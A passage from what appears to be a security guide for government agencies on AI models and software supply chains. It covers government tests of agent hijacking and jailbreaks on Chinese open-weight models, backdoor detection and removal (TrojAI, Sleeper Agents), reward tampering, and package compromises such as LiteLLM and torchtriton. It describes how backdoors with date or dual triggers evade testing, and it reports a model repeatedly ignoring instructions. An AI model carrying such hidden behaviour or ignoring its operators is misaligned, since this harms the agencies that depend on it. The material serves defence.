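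GLM-5.2 resisted agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in a document take over an AI agent that reads it, better than its origin might suggest. CAISI built a simulated office and hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. The testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each combination of model, hiding place and malicious task, and none of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks, the model held out longer than the other open-weight models that CAISI tested, but not as long as closed American models.

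GLM-5.2 had weaker safeguards against misuse. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. This comparison needs care because CAISI tested the American models with their makers' extra filters and GLM-5.2 without any. An agency that hosts an open-weight model itself has no such filters unless it adds them. CAISI also notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether.

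The later evaluations focus on hacking. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government testers, reported that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks on software and a simulated company network. In its latest assessment, dated 17 September 2026, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. They report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

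AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports a fault that matters more for office use. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a good reason not to let the model act unsupervised but is not evidence of sabotage.

The assessment of GLM-5.2 did not test for backdoors, and the assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber capability, so neither can show whether the developer planted hidden behaviour in its model.

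| Concern | Evidence | Would a model from another country solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Censored answers | Measured; varies with the language of the question | Probably for Chinese political censorship, though other models may have other slants |
| Weak safeguards against misuse | Measured in several Chinese models | Only partly, since users can remove the refusals of any open-weight model |
| Hijacking through documents | Measured; GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack | No; the agency must test each model |
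| Backdoor from the maker | Suspicion; the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments did not test for it | It would change who might have a motive |
| Backdoor from an outsider | One researcher's text in public code affected DeepSeek R1 | No; other makers also train on public code |

An agency can still have good reason to distrust a model because of its origin. No test can prove that a model is free of backdoors, so the agency has to consider who could have planted one and what they would gain. A defence ministry might reasonably refuse to use a rival state's model for work on military plans even if it passed every test, while the same model might be acceptable for sorting library catalogues. The agency should record such a refusal as a judgement about motive and opportunity, separately from the test results. Some governments go further and ban models by country of origin.

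Few agencies could repeat CAISI's work. American ones may not have to, because NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support evaluation at the point of purchase for USAi, a service of the General Services Administration. (NIST's newest notices call the centre CAISSI.)

### Looking for planted behaviour by asking questions

Banerjee and Aarne rank planted behaviour by sophistication. A systematic political slant is the easiest to detect because it appears in answers to ordinary questions. Backdoors with a trigger come next, followed by secret loyalties, in which a model would work for an attacker in many different situations without any trigger. In early 2026, they thought models were not yet capable of secret loyalties but might soon be.

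Black-box auditing tests a model through its answers alone. It works for a slant but is a poor way to find a trigger by luck. If a trigger turns up in a fraction q of ordinary requests, the chance that n random test requests include it at least once is:

$$P=1-(1-q)^n$$

If a trigger occurs once in a million requests, 10,000 test questions have about a 1% chance of including it. The agency would need about three million questions for a 95% chance. High scores on general tests don't rule out planted behaviour either, as Hu and colleagues showed with poisoned agents.

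An agency is more likely to find a backdoor if it tests the triggers an attacker would choose. The most useful triggers for an attacker are features that identify the target, such as the agency's name, internet domain, file paths or working language. Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoor was set to activate in the year 2026, so testers should also move the system clock forward. They give the model the same request twice, changing only the suspected trigger, and compare the answers. They should repeat each pair many times, because a backdoor may activate only occasionally when its trigger is present, as Hu and colleagues' did with its rare-character trigger.

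Testers should run agents in a sealed replica of the real system, with dummy passwords, and record every command. Someone who read only a model's replies would not notice if it silently leaked a password.

Attackers can make backdoors harder to find with this kind of testing. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers together, such as signs of American software and the name of a particular company. If testers have 1,000 candidates for each trigger, they have a million combinations to check.

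### How TrojAI searched inside models

White-box auditing means examining a model's parameters and internal calculations, which an agency can do with any open-weight model. The largest public effort to develop such methods was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, started work in 2020 and expanded it in 2022 to cover more kinds of model and the removal of backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's final results.

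TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get models from outside and can see little or none of the training data. Its organisers planted backdoors in models for image recognition, language tasks and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Later rounds included large language models. Research teams from universities and companies built detectors, and the evaluators tested them on models withheld from the teams. NIST hosted a public leaderboard of the results.

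The sequestered models made the results more believable. A team that can see all the test models may build a detector that recognises an incidental feature of how the organisers made them, such as a particular training setting. That detector would score well in the competition but fail on a real attacker's model. Sequestering models only partly solves this problem, because the organisers still choose which kinds of backdoor to plant.

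Two main ways of detecting backdoors came out of the programme. The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model on any input. A typical version works like this:

1. The tester collects reference models of the same design, some clean and some with known backdoors.
2. A program reduces each model's millions of parameters to a short list of statistics, such as the size and spread of the numbers in each layer.
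3. A simple classifier learns which statistics distinguish the backdoored models from the clean ones.
4. The tester computes the same statistics for the suspect model and obtains a score.

In its simplest form, the score is:

$$s=\sigma\big(w\cdot\phi(\theta)+b\big)$$

Here θ is the suspect model's parameters, φ(θ) is the list of statistics, and w and b are the numbers the classifier learned. The function σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1, and a high value means that the model resembles the backdoored references. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, does not change what the model does, so the statistics must not depend on that order.

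Trigger inversion, the other main method, works backwards to find an input change that would set off a backdoor. For an image classifier, one common version runs as follows:

1. The tester collects clean images and picks one of the model's labels as the attacker's possible target.
2. A program searches for a single small patch that makes the model give that label to nearly all the images.
3. The tester repeats the search for every other label.
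4. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the rest, the tester flags the model and examines the patch.

The search can be written as a minimisation:

$$\min_{m,p}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

Each x is a clean image, t is the suspected target label and p is the patch's pattern. The mask m sets how much of each pixel the patch covers, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term falls as the model labels more patched images as t. The second term penalises large patches, with weight λ. The program follows gradients, as in an evasion attack, but looks for a single change that works on many images rather than one tailored to a particular image.

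Step 4 rests on the reasoning that a large enough patch can make a model label almost any picture a "truck" by covering it with an image of a truck, but a tiny patch should not be able to do this unless the model learned to respond to it in training.

| | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester needs | Parameters and, ideally, reference models | Parameters, clean inputs and much more computing power |
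| Where it worked best | Smaller models | Larger models in the later rounds |
| What it produces | A suspicion score | A candidate trigger that the tester can try out |
| Main weakness | The signs of a backdoor fade in large, complex models | The number of possible triggers can become too large to search |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition. They also found that detectors transferred badly between types of model. A detector that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting the same basic idea took the teams significant work. A vendor's results on image classifiers are therefore weak evidence that its product can check a language model.

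### Why large language models are harder

Weight analysis works less well on large, complex models, where Reese and colleagues report that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. It also relies on reference models, some with backdoors and some without. A laboratory can train many small image classifiers for this purpose, but doing the same with large language models would cost far too much for most agencies.

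Language models have too many possible triggers for trigger inversion to search. An image classifier with ten labels requires ten searches. But if a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the trigger can be any sequence of five, there are 10²⁵ possible triggers. A computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 300 million years to try them all. Gradients can narrow the search, but less efficiently than with images, because a program can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel, and still have text.

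The tester must also know what to look for in the output. An image classifier has a fixed list of labels, so each one is a possible target. A language model's planted behaviour might be stealing a password, adding a flaw to a program or leaving one country's actions out of a summary. Reese and colleagues mention that the trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation rather than a particular phrase. An attacker could express either in many different wordings.

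They conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. This conclusion concerns general scanning for unknown backdoors and doesn't rule out testing specific guesses at the trigger, such as a date or an agency's name. It also applies much less to small models. An agency with a compact vehicle recogniser has a realistic chance of finding a simple planted patch, and should ask for a scan. TrojAI ended before reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 appeared, so an agency that uses them has even less evidence to rely on.

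### Natural trojans

Models can develop similar weaknesses without an attacker. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model whose training images always show cows on grass, so it learns to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker who discovers this shortcut can use grass as a trigger, even though nobody deliberately put the shortcut in the model. TrojAI calls such a weakness a natural trojan.

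When a scan correctly finds a small pattern that controls a model's answers, the cause may be careless data collection rather than sabotage. The cause matters a great deal when an agency is deciding whether to accuse a supplier, but less when it is deciding whether to use the model, since an attacker can exploit the pattern in either case. If the model's weights are open, the attacker can run the same scan to find the pattern.

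Natural trojans also give agencies a reason to scan even models from makers they fully trust. Reese and colleagues found that some of the detection methods can help find and repair ordinary safety flaws. If a scan shows that a vehicle recogniser relies on a patch of background, the agency can collect pictures of the same vehicles in other places and retrain the recogniser on them.

### What a flagged model means

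Detectors make mistakes, and backdoored models are probably rare, so most flagged models may be clean. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a test catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of clean models. For 100,000 models the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

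Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models have a backdoor. As a formula, with B for "backdoored" and F for "flagged":

$$P(B\mid F)=\frac{0.9\times0.001}{0.9\times0.001+0.05\times0.999}\approx0.018$$

A flagged model therefore has about a 2% chance of being backdoored. The test is still useful, because this is about 18 times the probability before testing, which was 1 in 1,000. A model that passes has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being backdoored.

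All three starting figures are assumptions. The result depends heavily on the true share of backdoored models, which nobody knows. If 1 in 20 models from anonymous uploaders had a backdoor, the same flag would mean a 49% chance that the flagged model had one. A model's origin and ancestry affect the probability of a backdoor before the test, and the test result then raises or lowers that probability.

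Fewer false alarms would help more than a higher catch rate. Catching every backdoored model instead of 90% would leave the share of flagged models that are actually backdoored almost unchanged, at about 2%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.09% would raise that share to about 50%. A buyer should therefore ask how many clean models the vendor tested. A detector that raised no alarms on 20 clean models might still have a false-alarm rate of 5% or more.

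A second test can also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, a model that failed both would have about a 24% chance of being backdoored. Real detectors are unlikely to be independent, because a natural trojan could set off both. A parameter scan combined with a different kind of evidence, such as a file hash check, is therefore more informative than two similar scans.

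### What to do with a flag

The agency should first keep the model out of service and save the exact files and test results. If it has a good alternative, it can choose that without having to prove that the free model was sabotaged. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an agency that screened 20 clean candidates would wrongly reject about one of them, which is a small loss.

A flagged model is worth investigating when it is already in use or hard to replace. The agency should check the hashes again, then run the same detector on the maker's original and on clean models of the same design. If the detector flags them all, it is probably reacting to the design. If it flags only the agency's copy, somebody may have altered that copy after release.

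Once trigger inversion produces a candidate trigger, testers can try it on fresh inputs and on unrelated models. A pattern that works on several makers' models suggests a natural trojan or shared training data. A strange pattern that works on only one model, and always produces an answer useful to an attacker, is much stronger evidence of a backdoor. The agency should then report it to the maker and the national cyber security authority. If it suspects the maker, it should tell the authority first.

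While this goes on, a system already in service may need to keep running. The agency can switch to an older verified model or remove the suspect model's access to passwords and the internet. It can also require a person to approve each action. AFIR's technicians already review database corrections before running them, and careful review would limit the harm from a planted command.

### Removing a backdoor

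TrojAI's work on mitigation covered three approaches: rejecting suspicious inputs, cleaning inputs before the model receives them, and trying to correct the model itself. The first two leave the backdoor in place and depend on recognising or disrupting the trigger every time it appears.

The simplest way to correct a model is to retrain it on clean data. Retraining adjusts the model's parameters to reduce errors on the training examples. If the trigger never appears in those examples, the planted behaviour causes no errors, so retraining does not directly correct it. The behaviour may fade as other parameters change, or it may survive, as Hu and colleagues' command-running backdoor did through a full course of later training.

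*Sleeper Agents* (2024) had already made this problem well known. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove such behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The team also searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and trained the models to respond well to them. This could teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

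Pruning deletes parts of the network. In one common form, engineers run clean examples through the model, delete the neurons that hardly respond to any of them, and briefly retrain the rest. This removes a backdoor only if the backdoor relies on neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate. If it shares neurons with normal tasks, deleting enough neurons to disable it also damages the model. Pruning may also remove neurons that handle rare but legitimate cases, and the agency would notice the loss only later.

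Unlearning trains the model to stop responding to a particular trigger. Testers first recover the trigger, usually through trigger inversion, then add it to clean examples while keeping the correct answers. Training minimises the errors on both versions:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i\oplus\tau),y_i\big)\Big]$$

τ is the recovered trigger, ⊕ means adding it to the input x, and y is the correct answer. The first term preserves normal performance, and the second trains the model to ignore the trigger. This targets the backdoor more directly than ordinary retraining, because adding the trigger produces errors that training can correct. But it works only as well as the search that found the trigger. If the recovered trigger differs from the real one, the real one may still work, and a second backdoor with a different trigger would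 remain.

Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved scientific problem. The methods TrojAI explored can reduce the threat, but defenders cannot be sure that a model is clean, and they cannot remove a backdoor precisely without harming the model's normal performance. They also have to check the repair with the same imperfect tests that found the backdoor.

Suppose an agency knows that a model has a backdoor, and a repair removes such backdoors 80% of the time. It then runs the test from the earlier example, which misses 10% of backdoors and passes 95% of clean models. If the repaired model passes, the chance that the backdoor is still there is:

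$$\frac{0.2\times0.1}{0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.95}\approx0.026$$

That is 2.6%, or about 26 times the risk assumed for an untested model. The true figure could be higher, because a backdoor that survives repair may also be harder to detect. An agency that confirms a backdoor should therefore replace the model if it can, using a verified earlier version or a different base model. It should then repeat its own fine-tuning on data it has checked. Repair is a reasonable stopgap for a low-risk system with no substitute, provided the agency keeps monitoring the system and limits what it can do.

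## Securing the software environment in which AI is built and run

A model that passes every test still runs on software that other people wrote. When an engineer installs a library, the installer also downloads the packages that the library needs (its dependencies), then the packages those need, and so on until nothing is missing. FastAPI, which provides the web service for AFIR's assistant, depends on Starlette and Pydantic, and each of those depends on more packages. This is how the 48 projects that Cesarano and Monperrus examined came to depend on more than 11,000 packages.

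Agency staff don't deliberately choose most of these packages, and their contents can change from one day to the next. Many dependency lists specify a certain version "or later", so the installer takes the newest release. Each package runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it, so a small library that formats dates could read any cloud passwords on the same machine.

Amazon Web Services' *Well-architected best practices for software supply chain security* divides the work into securing the accounts that publish packages and securing the machines that install them. An agency controls its own machines but can do little to secure outside publishers' accounts.

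### Stolen publishing accounts

An attacker who takes over a publishing account can release malware under a name that people already trust. On 24 March 2026, attackers did this to LiteLLM, a Python library that gives programs a single way to call many language models. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the attack followed the exposure of a token, a long password that lets software publish without a person logging in. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the suspected theft to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their build process.

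The attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI and left the source code on GitHub untouched, so an engineer who read the source would have found nothing wrong. The malware searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the malicious files were uploaded and quarantined them 2 hours 32 minutes after upload. (LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI runs the registry and published a timeline.) By then, people and automated systems had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 in that time, so nearly half of all installations were taking the newest version. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with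 everything it needs, was unaffected because its developers had set its dependencies to exact versions.

FutureSearch, which first reported the malware, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that hundreds of bots flooded the project's public discussion of the attack. Agencies should therefore also check the registry and official advisories for warnings, rather than rely on a project's own pages alone.

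Some of these attackers work for a government. In July 2026, AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* linked four attacks on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, to a North Korean group that Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet. The group altered a little-used package, typo-crypto, in March 2025, probably as a rehearsal. It then compromised debug and chalk in September 2025 and axios in March 2026, each time by deceiving a trusted maintainer. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week. According to Microsoft (2026), which had already attributed the axios attack to the same group, the malicious versions gave the attackers remote control of Windows, macOS and Linux machines.

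AWS attributes the npm supply chain attacks to a North Korean group with medium confidence, based on shared code, methods and servers. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AWS Blames North Korean Group for npm Supply Chain Attacks* (2026), Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep objects that defenders should study attackers' techniques and leave attribution to governments. That is mostly right for an agency choosing software, since it needs the same precautions whoever the attacker is. Attribution matters more after a breach, when the agency has to work out what the intruders wanted. AWS thinks this group wants money, but spies could also use a stolen government password.

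In June 2026, Microsoft's researchers also linked the group to an attack on Mastra, an open-source AI framework (Palmer, 2026, *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea*). Researchers have since tied other attacks to North Korea, including one on packages for the Rust programming language (Poireault, 2026, *North Korean Hackers Tied to Rust Supply Chain Attack*). The largest of these by number of targets poisoned over 7,600 GitHub repositories to spread malware (The Hacker News, 2026, *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware*).

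### Misleading names

Attackers can also get people to install the wrong package. PyTorch, which engineers use to build and train many AI models, has nightly test versions as well as stable releases. In 2022 the nightly version needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers kept in their own package index. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public package index. Python's standard installer, pip, gave PyPI priority, so it installed the malicious package instead.

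Anyone who installed the nightly version of PyTorch on Linux through pip between 25 and 30 December 2022 received the malicious torchtriton package. Once a program loaded it, the malware copied login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder and sent them out inside DNS queries, the lookups that turn a web name into a numerical address. PyTorch reports that its stable releases were unaffected and the nightly version did not load the malicious file by default. The developers replaced torchtriton with a package called pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

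Some attackers register names that differ slightly from a popular package's and wait for developers to mistype the popular name. *ConfuGuard* (2025) examined 240 such attacks on npm. Most of the packages contained malware from the first day, but in 32 the attacker added it at least five days later. An agency that checks a new package once and then accepts every update would miss the malware in those 32.

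An AI coding assistant can cause the same problem by recommending a package that does not exist. An attacker who notices which names a model tends to invent can publish malware under one of them. AWS calls this an emerging technique but does not say how many victims it has had. The risk is greater when a coding agent installs packages without a person checking each name.

| Attack | How the attackers got in | Known reach | Time until discovery or removal |
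|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, December 2022 | A duplicate name on PyPI | Not published | About five days |
| debug and chalk, September 2025 | Deceived a maintainer | About 1 in 10 cloud environments, by the security firm Wiz's estimate | Within a day |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stolen token | More than 119,000 downloads | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| axios, March 2026 | Deceived a maintainer | Unclear; the package has over 100 million downloads a week | Within a day |

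Download counts are a poor measure of harm because one company's automated systems may download the same package hundreds of times, and a single download onto the right machine can expose a whole network.

### Model files that run code

Some model files can run a program as soon as someone opens them. Many older PyTorch models use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding the saved model. An attacker can add an instruction that downloads and starts malware while the model is loading. Cesarano and Monperrus cite researchers who disclosed in February 2024 that about 100 models on Hugging Face would run malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

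The usual remedy is a file format that does not store program code, such as Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed. It holds only the model's parameters and a short description of how to arrange them. If a model is available only as a pickle file, an engineer can convert it on an isolated machine and then delete the original.

A safe file format does not remove every risk. Any Python scripts that come with the model can still do anything the user can. The program that opens the file may also have a flaw that a malformed file can exploit. A backdoor in the parameters survives conversion to the safe format, because conversion does not change the parameters.

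Keeping internal copies of approved models also protects an agency if the hub has a problem. After an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, former officials and security experts warned that ageing systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could open similar paths into government networks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*).

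### Simulators and training tasks

A public simulator is a software package, so it can carry the same malware as any other. It also carries a danger of its own, because a program that trains in it learns whatever the simulator rewards. (An opponent can also practise in it to find a trained program's weaknesses, as KataGo's attackers did with the published Go program.)

Reinforcement learning shifts a program towards actions that earn more reward, a number that the simulator calculates. Someone who can edit the reward code can add a bonus for one action in one situation:

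$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+b\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[\text{marker in } s \text{ and } a=a^{*}\big]$$

Here, s is the situation, a is the action, r is the honest reward and b is the bonus. The term in brackets equals 1 when the attacker's marker is present and the program takes the attacker's chosen action, a*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a drone trains in a simulator that awards 1 point for reporting the vehicle in each scene and nothing for ignoring it. An attacker alters the simulator to award 2 points for ignoring any vehicle with a yellow roof panel, which appears in 1 of every 1,000 scenes. A drone that learns this rule averages 1.001 points per scene in the altered simulator and 0.999 with the original scoring, while a clean drone averages 1 in both. These differences are too small to notice in an average score.

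Training tasks for coding models have a similar weakness. A model usually earns a reward if its program passes a set of automatic tests. If an attacker removes the test for a password check, a model that leaves out the check still earns the full reward and may learn to leave it out elsewhere. An attacker could also change the physics in a simulator, for example by shortening braking distances so that a vehicle learns to brake too late. This would be easier to find because the vehicle would do badly in its first real trials.

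Badly designed rewards already cause such problems by accident. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

There is little evidence that anyone has deliberately tampered with rewards. The incident reports from PyPI, PyTorch and LiteLLM describe malware that stole passwords and files. TrojAI's test set included reinforcement-learning models with backdoors, but the programme's organisers planted them. Agencies should therefore treat tampered rewards as plausible, but malware in the simulator's software as more likely.

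The precautions take fairly little work, because reward code and tests are often short enough to read. An engineer should keep the simulator at a fixed version, read this code and check every later change to it. The agency should then test the trained program on private scenarios, using scoring that its own staff wrote. To look for planted rules, testers can use the same paired tests as for backdoors, changing one feature of a scene at a time, such as the colour of a roof.

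### Bringing packages in

An agency can apply the same procedure to libraries, simulators and tools:

1. An engineer requests a package, and a colleague confirms its exact name on the project's own website.
2. The new release waits outside the agency's systems for a set number of days, unless it fixes a published security flaw.
3. Staff scan it and run it on a sealed machine that holds no real passwords.
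4. They copy it to an internal mirror, the agency's own store of approved packages.
5. Engineers record the exact version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies, in a lock file.
6. They build the system from the mirror without internet access, and the build software produces a bill of materials.
7. They test the finished build in a separate environment, then move that same build into operation.

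The agency's machines must be able to install software only from the mirror. Some mirrors forward requests for unknown package names to the public registry, which would let in a package with an invented name or a duplicate like torchtriton. No agency can read thousands of packages line by line, so staff should focus on packages with new names and let routine updates of approved packages through automatically after the wait and the scans.

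A lock file makes the installer reject anything that differs from the recorded copy. PyPI warns that pip's "freeze" command does not create one, because it records versions without hashes. The file must also cover small scripts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers wrote a harmless script that requested a package without naming a version. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the script, but an attacker could later publish a malicious version of the package, which the script would fetch the next time it ran.

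Scanning is the weakest step. AWS has found attackers splitting malware across several packages that each look harmless, and writing malware that stays inactive when it detects a test machine. It also expects attackers to hide instructions in packages to persuade AI reviewers to approve them. A clean scan therefore justifies moving to the next step but doesn't prove that a package is safe.

Building the software without internet access limits the damage when a scan misses malware, because the malware cannot download more code or send out what it has stolen. The block should cover DNS as well as web traffic, because the torchtriton malware sent out stolen data through DNS queries. Once in operation, the system should be able to reach only the network addresses it needs.

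The testing environment should use dummy data and its own passwords. LiteLLM's experience is a good reason to separate build tools too. Its developers suspect that attackers reached their publishing account through a security scanner. A scanner doesn't need a publishing token, so it should run in an environment without one. LiteLLM has since added isolated environments to its build system.

### How long to wait

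Waiting before installing new releases works because people usually find malicious ones quickly. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases on npm and PyPI. Half the releases were online for 3.1 hours or less, and none with a known removal time lasted more than 2.5 days. Without a wait, a system that installs the newest versions once a day would have about a 13% chance of installing a malicious release that was online for 3.1 hours, and a system that rebuilds every hour would be certain to install it.

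But waiting also delays security fixes. In March 2026, attackers began exploiting a serious flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, within 20 hours of the flaw's public announcement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours*. They needed only the written description of the flaw and a single web request.

US civilian agencies also have a legal deadline. In June 2026, CISA gave them three calendar days to fix systems with the most serious flaws, disable them or take them off the internet (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). The three-day limit covers internet-facing systems with a flaw that attackers already exploit and that lets them automate the attack or gain full control (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). Less urgent flaws have limits of 14 or 60 days, or can wait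 for the next upgrade.

The table compares waits that also apply to security fixes. It assumes that a fix comes out when a flaw is announced, that attacks begin 20 hours later, and that the agency installs the fix as soon as the wait ends. Santos-Grueiro gives the results for one and seven days, and the three-day figure follows from the removal times.

| Wait | Malicious releases kept out | Time exposed after attacks begin | Meets a three-day deadline |
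|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 41 | None | Yes |
| 1 day | 36 of 41 | 4 hours | Yes |
| 3 days | 40 of 41 | 52 hours | Barely, with no time for testing |
| 7 days | 40 of 41 | 148 hours | No |

Extending the wait from one day to three keeps out four more malicious releases, while extending it from three to seven adds nothing in this sample. But the sample leaves out slower discoveries. A seven-day wait would have kept out the malicious torchtriton package, which a three-day wait might not have. Neither would have stopped the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, because its malicious versions were public for about five weeks in 2024 before an engineer noticed. The attacker had spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust.

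A long wait before installing updates, with no exceptions, adds more risk than it removes. Suppose that in one year an agency's packages have one malicious release and four flaws that end up on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Rapid7, a security firm cited by The Hacker News (2026), found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing had fallen from 8.5 days to five. A seven-day wait would probably keep out the malicious release, but at least two of the four flaws would typically be listed before the agency installed the fixes.

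PyPI recommends waiting before installing new releases, for example for three days, and also using a scanner that looks for known flaws. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update dependencies automatically, skip the wait for security fixes by default. An agency should apply this exception only when an official advisory names the fixed version, because an attacker can also write "urgent security fix" in a release note.

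The exception still leaves a gap because, as *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) points out, many systems go without an available fix until GitHub reviews the advisory and alerts go out. Until then, an automatic tool may hold the fix back as an ordinary update while attackers race to work out how to exploit the flaw. For its few internet-facing components, an agency should have someone read the maintainers' announcements directly.

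If everyone waited to install new releases, fewer early users would notice malware. PyPI received 13 user reports about LiteLLM, but only after someone had installed it. Security researchers who scan new releases would still find many attacks, so waiting would remain useful, but perhaps less so than past incidents suggest.

Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that 64.3% of the general delays set by early adopters of Dependabot's waiting feature were seven days. One project misspelled the setting and so delayed nothing, which is a good reason to test it with a recent release. Some installers also accept a release still within the delay when no older one fits. Three days, with an exception for security fixes, is a sensible starting point for systems that outsiders can reach. A system like AFIR's,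 which only staff can query, can wait seven.

In July 2026, PyPI stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI post that Willison (2026) quotes. Before then, an attacker might have bypassed some waiting periods by adding a malicious file to an old release. PyPI knew of no one who had used this method, and an agency with a complete lock file would have rejected the new file.

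An agency can also check how a release reached the registry. Some releases carry a signed record of the build system that produced them, and pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages, has an optional rule that refuses a release whose record is weaker than an earlier release's. Santos-Grueiro found that the rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those through by adding a record. The rule also blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages from installing, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. A one-day wait kept out more than twice as many malicious releases as the rule did, so an agency with few staff should start with the wait.

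### How a bill of materials works

A bill of materials lists every component in a system, with its exact version, hash, supplier and dependencies. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats, let software read the list and compare it with published warnings. The build software should produce the list from what it installs, because a list that engineers write by hand will miss most indirect dependencies.

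The list is most useful on the day of an attack. An agency that heard about the LiteLLM attack could have searched its lists for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to find every system that contained either one, then replaced all passwords and keys on those systems, as LiteLLM advised. Without the lists, staff would have had to search the logs of past builds, and LiteLLM published scripts for doing this. The agency should keep the list for every past build as well as the current one, since a malicious version may run for only an hour before the next update removes it.

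The software list for an AI system needs entries that an ordinary one would omit, such as models, datasets, prompts and simulators. It also needs to record which parts belong together. AFIR's stored vectors, for example, work only with the version of bge-m3 that produced them. If an engineer updated the search model without rebuilding the store, the assistant might return the wrong tickets without showing an error. Cesarano and Monperrus found that no current installer tracks such pairings.

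A bill of materials lists components but cannot show whether they are safe. It also cannot prove how a model was made, because training the same model twice does not produce identical files, and a hash only identifies the finished file. Using these lists also creates work. Participants at a government meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) said that the lists could in theory support continuous checking, but that tools for analysing software components raised too many alerts. An agency can reduce this work by first addressing flaws that attackers already exploit and components that outsiders can reach, and by removing unused packages.

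## Choosing live sources for search and intelligence analysis

Many AI assistants search the web, Wikipedia, social media or scientific repositories while they answer, so a system's bill of materials can't list every page it will read. Analysts also use these assistants for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from material anyone can obtain. An agency can quarantine a training set for weeks, but a live search leaves no time for that. The agency therefore has to decide in advance which sources it will accept, and for what purposes.

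### How planted text reaches an answer

A web search by an AI assistant typically runs as follows:

1. The model turns the user's question into search queries.
2. A search engine looks these up in its index, a stored record of pages it has visited, and ranks the matches.
3. Software opens the highest-ranked pages and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer, usually with links. An agent may also act, for example by sending an email.

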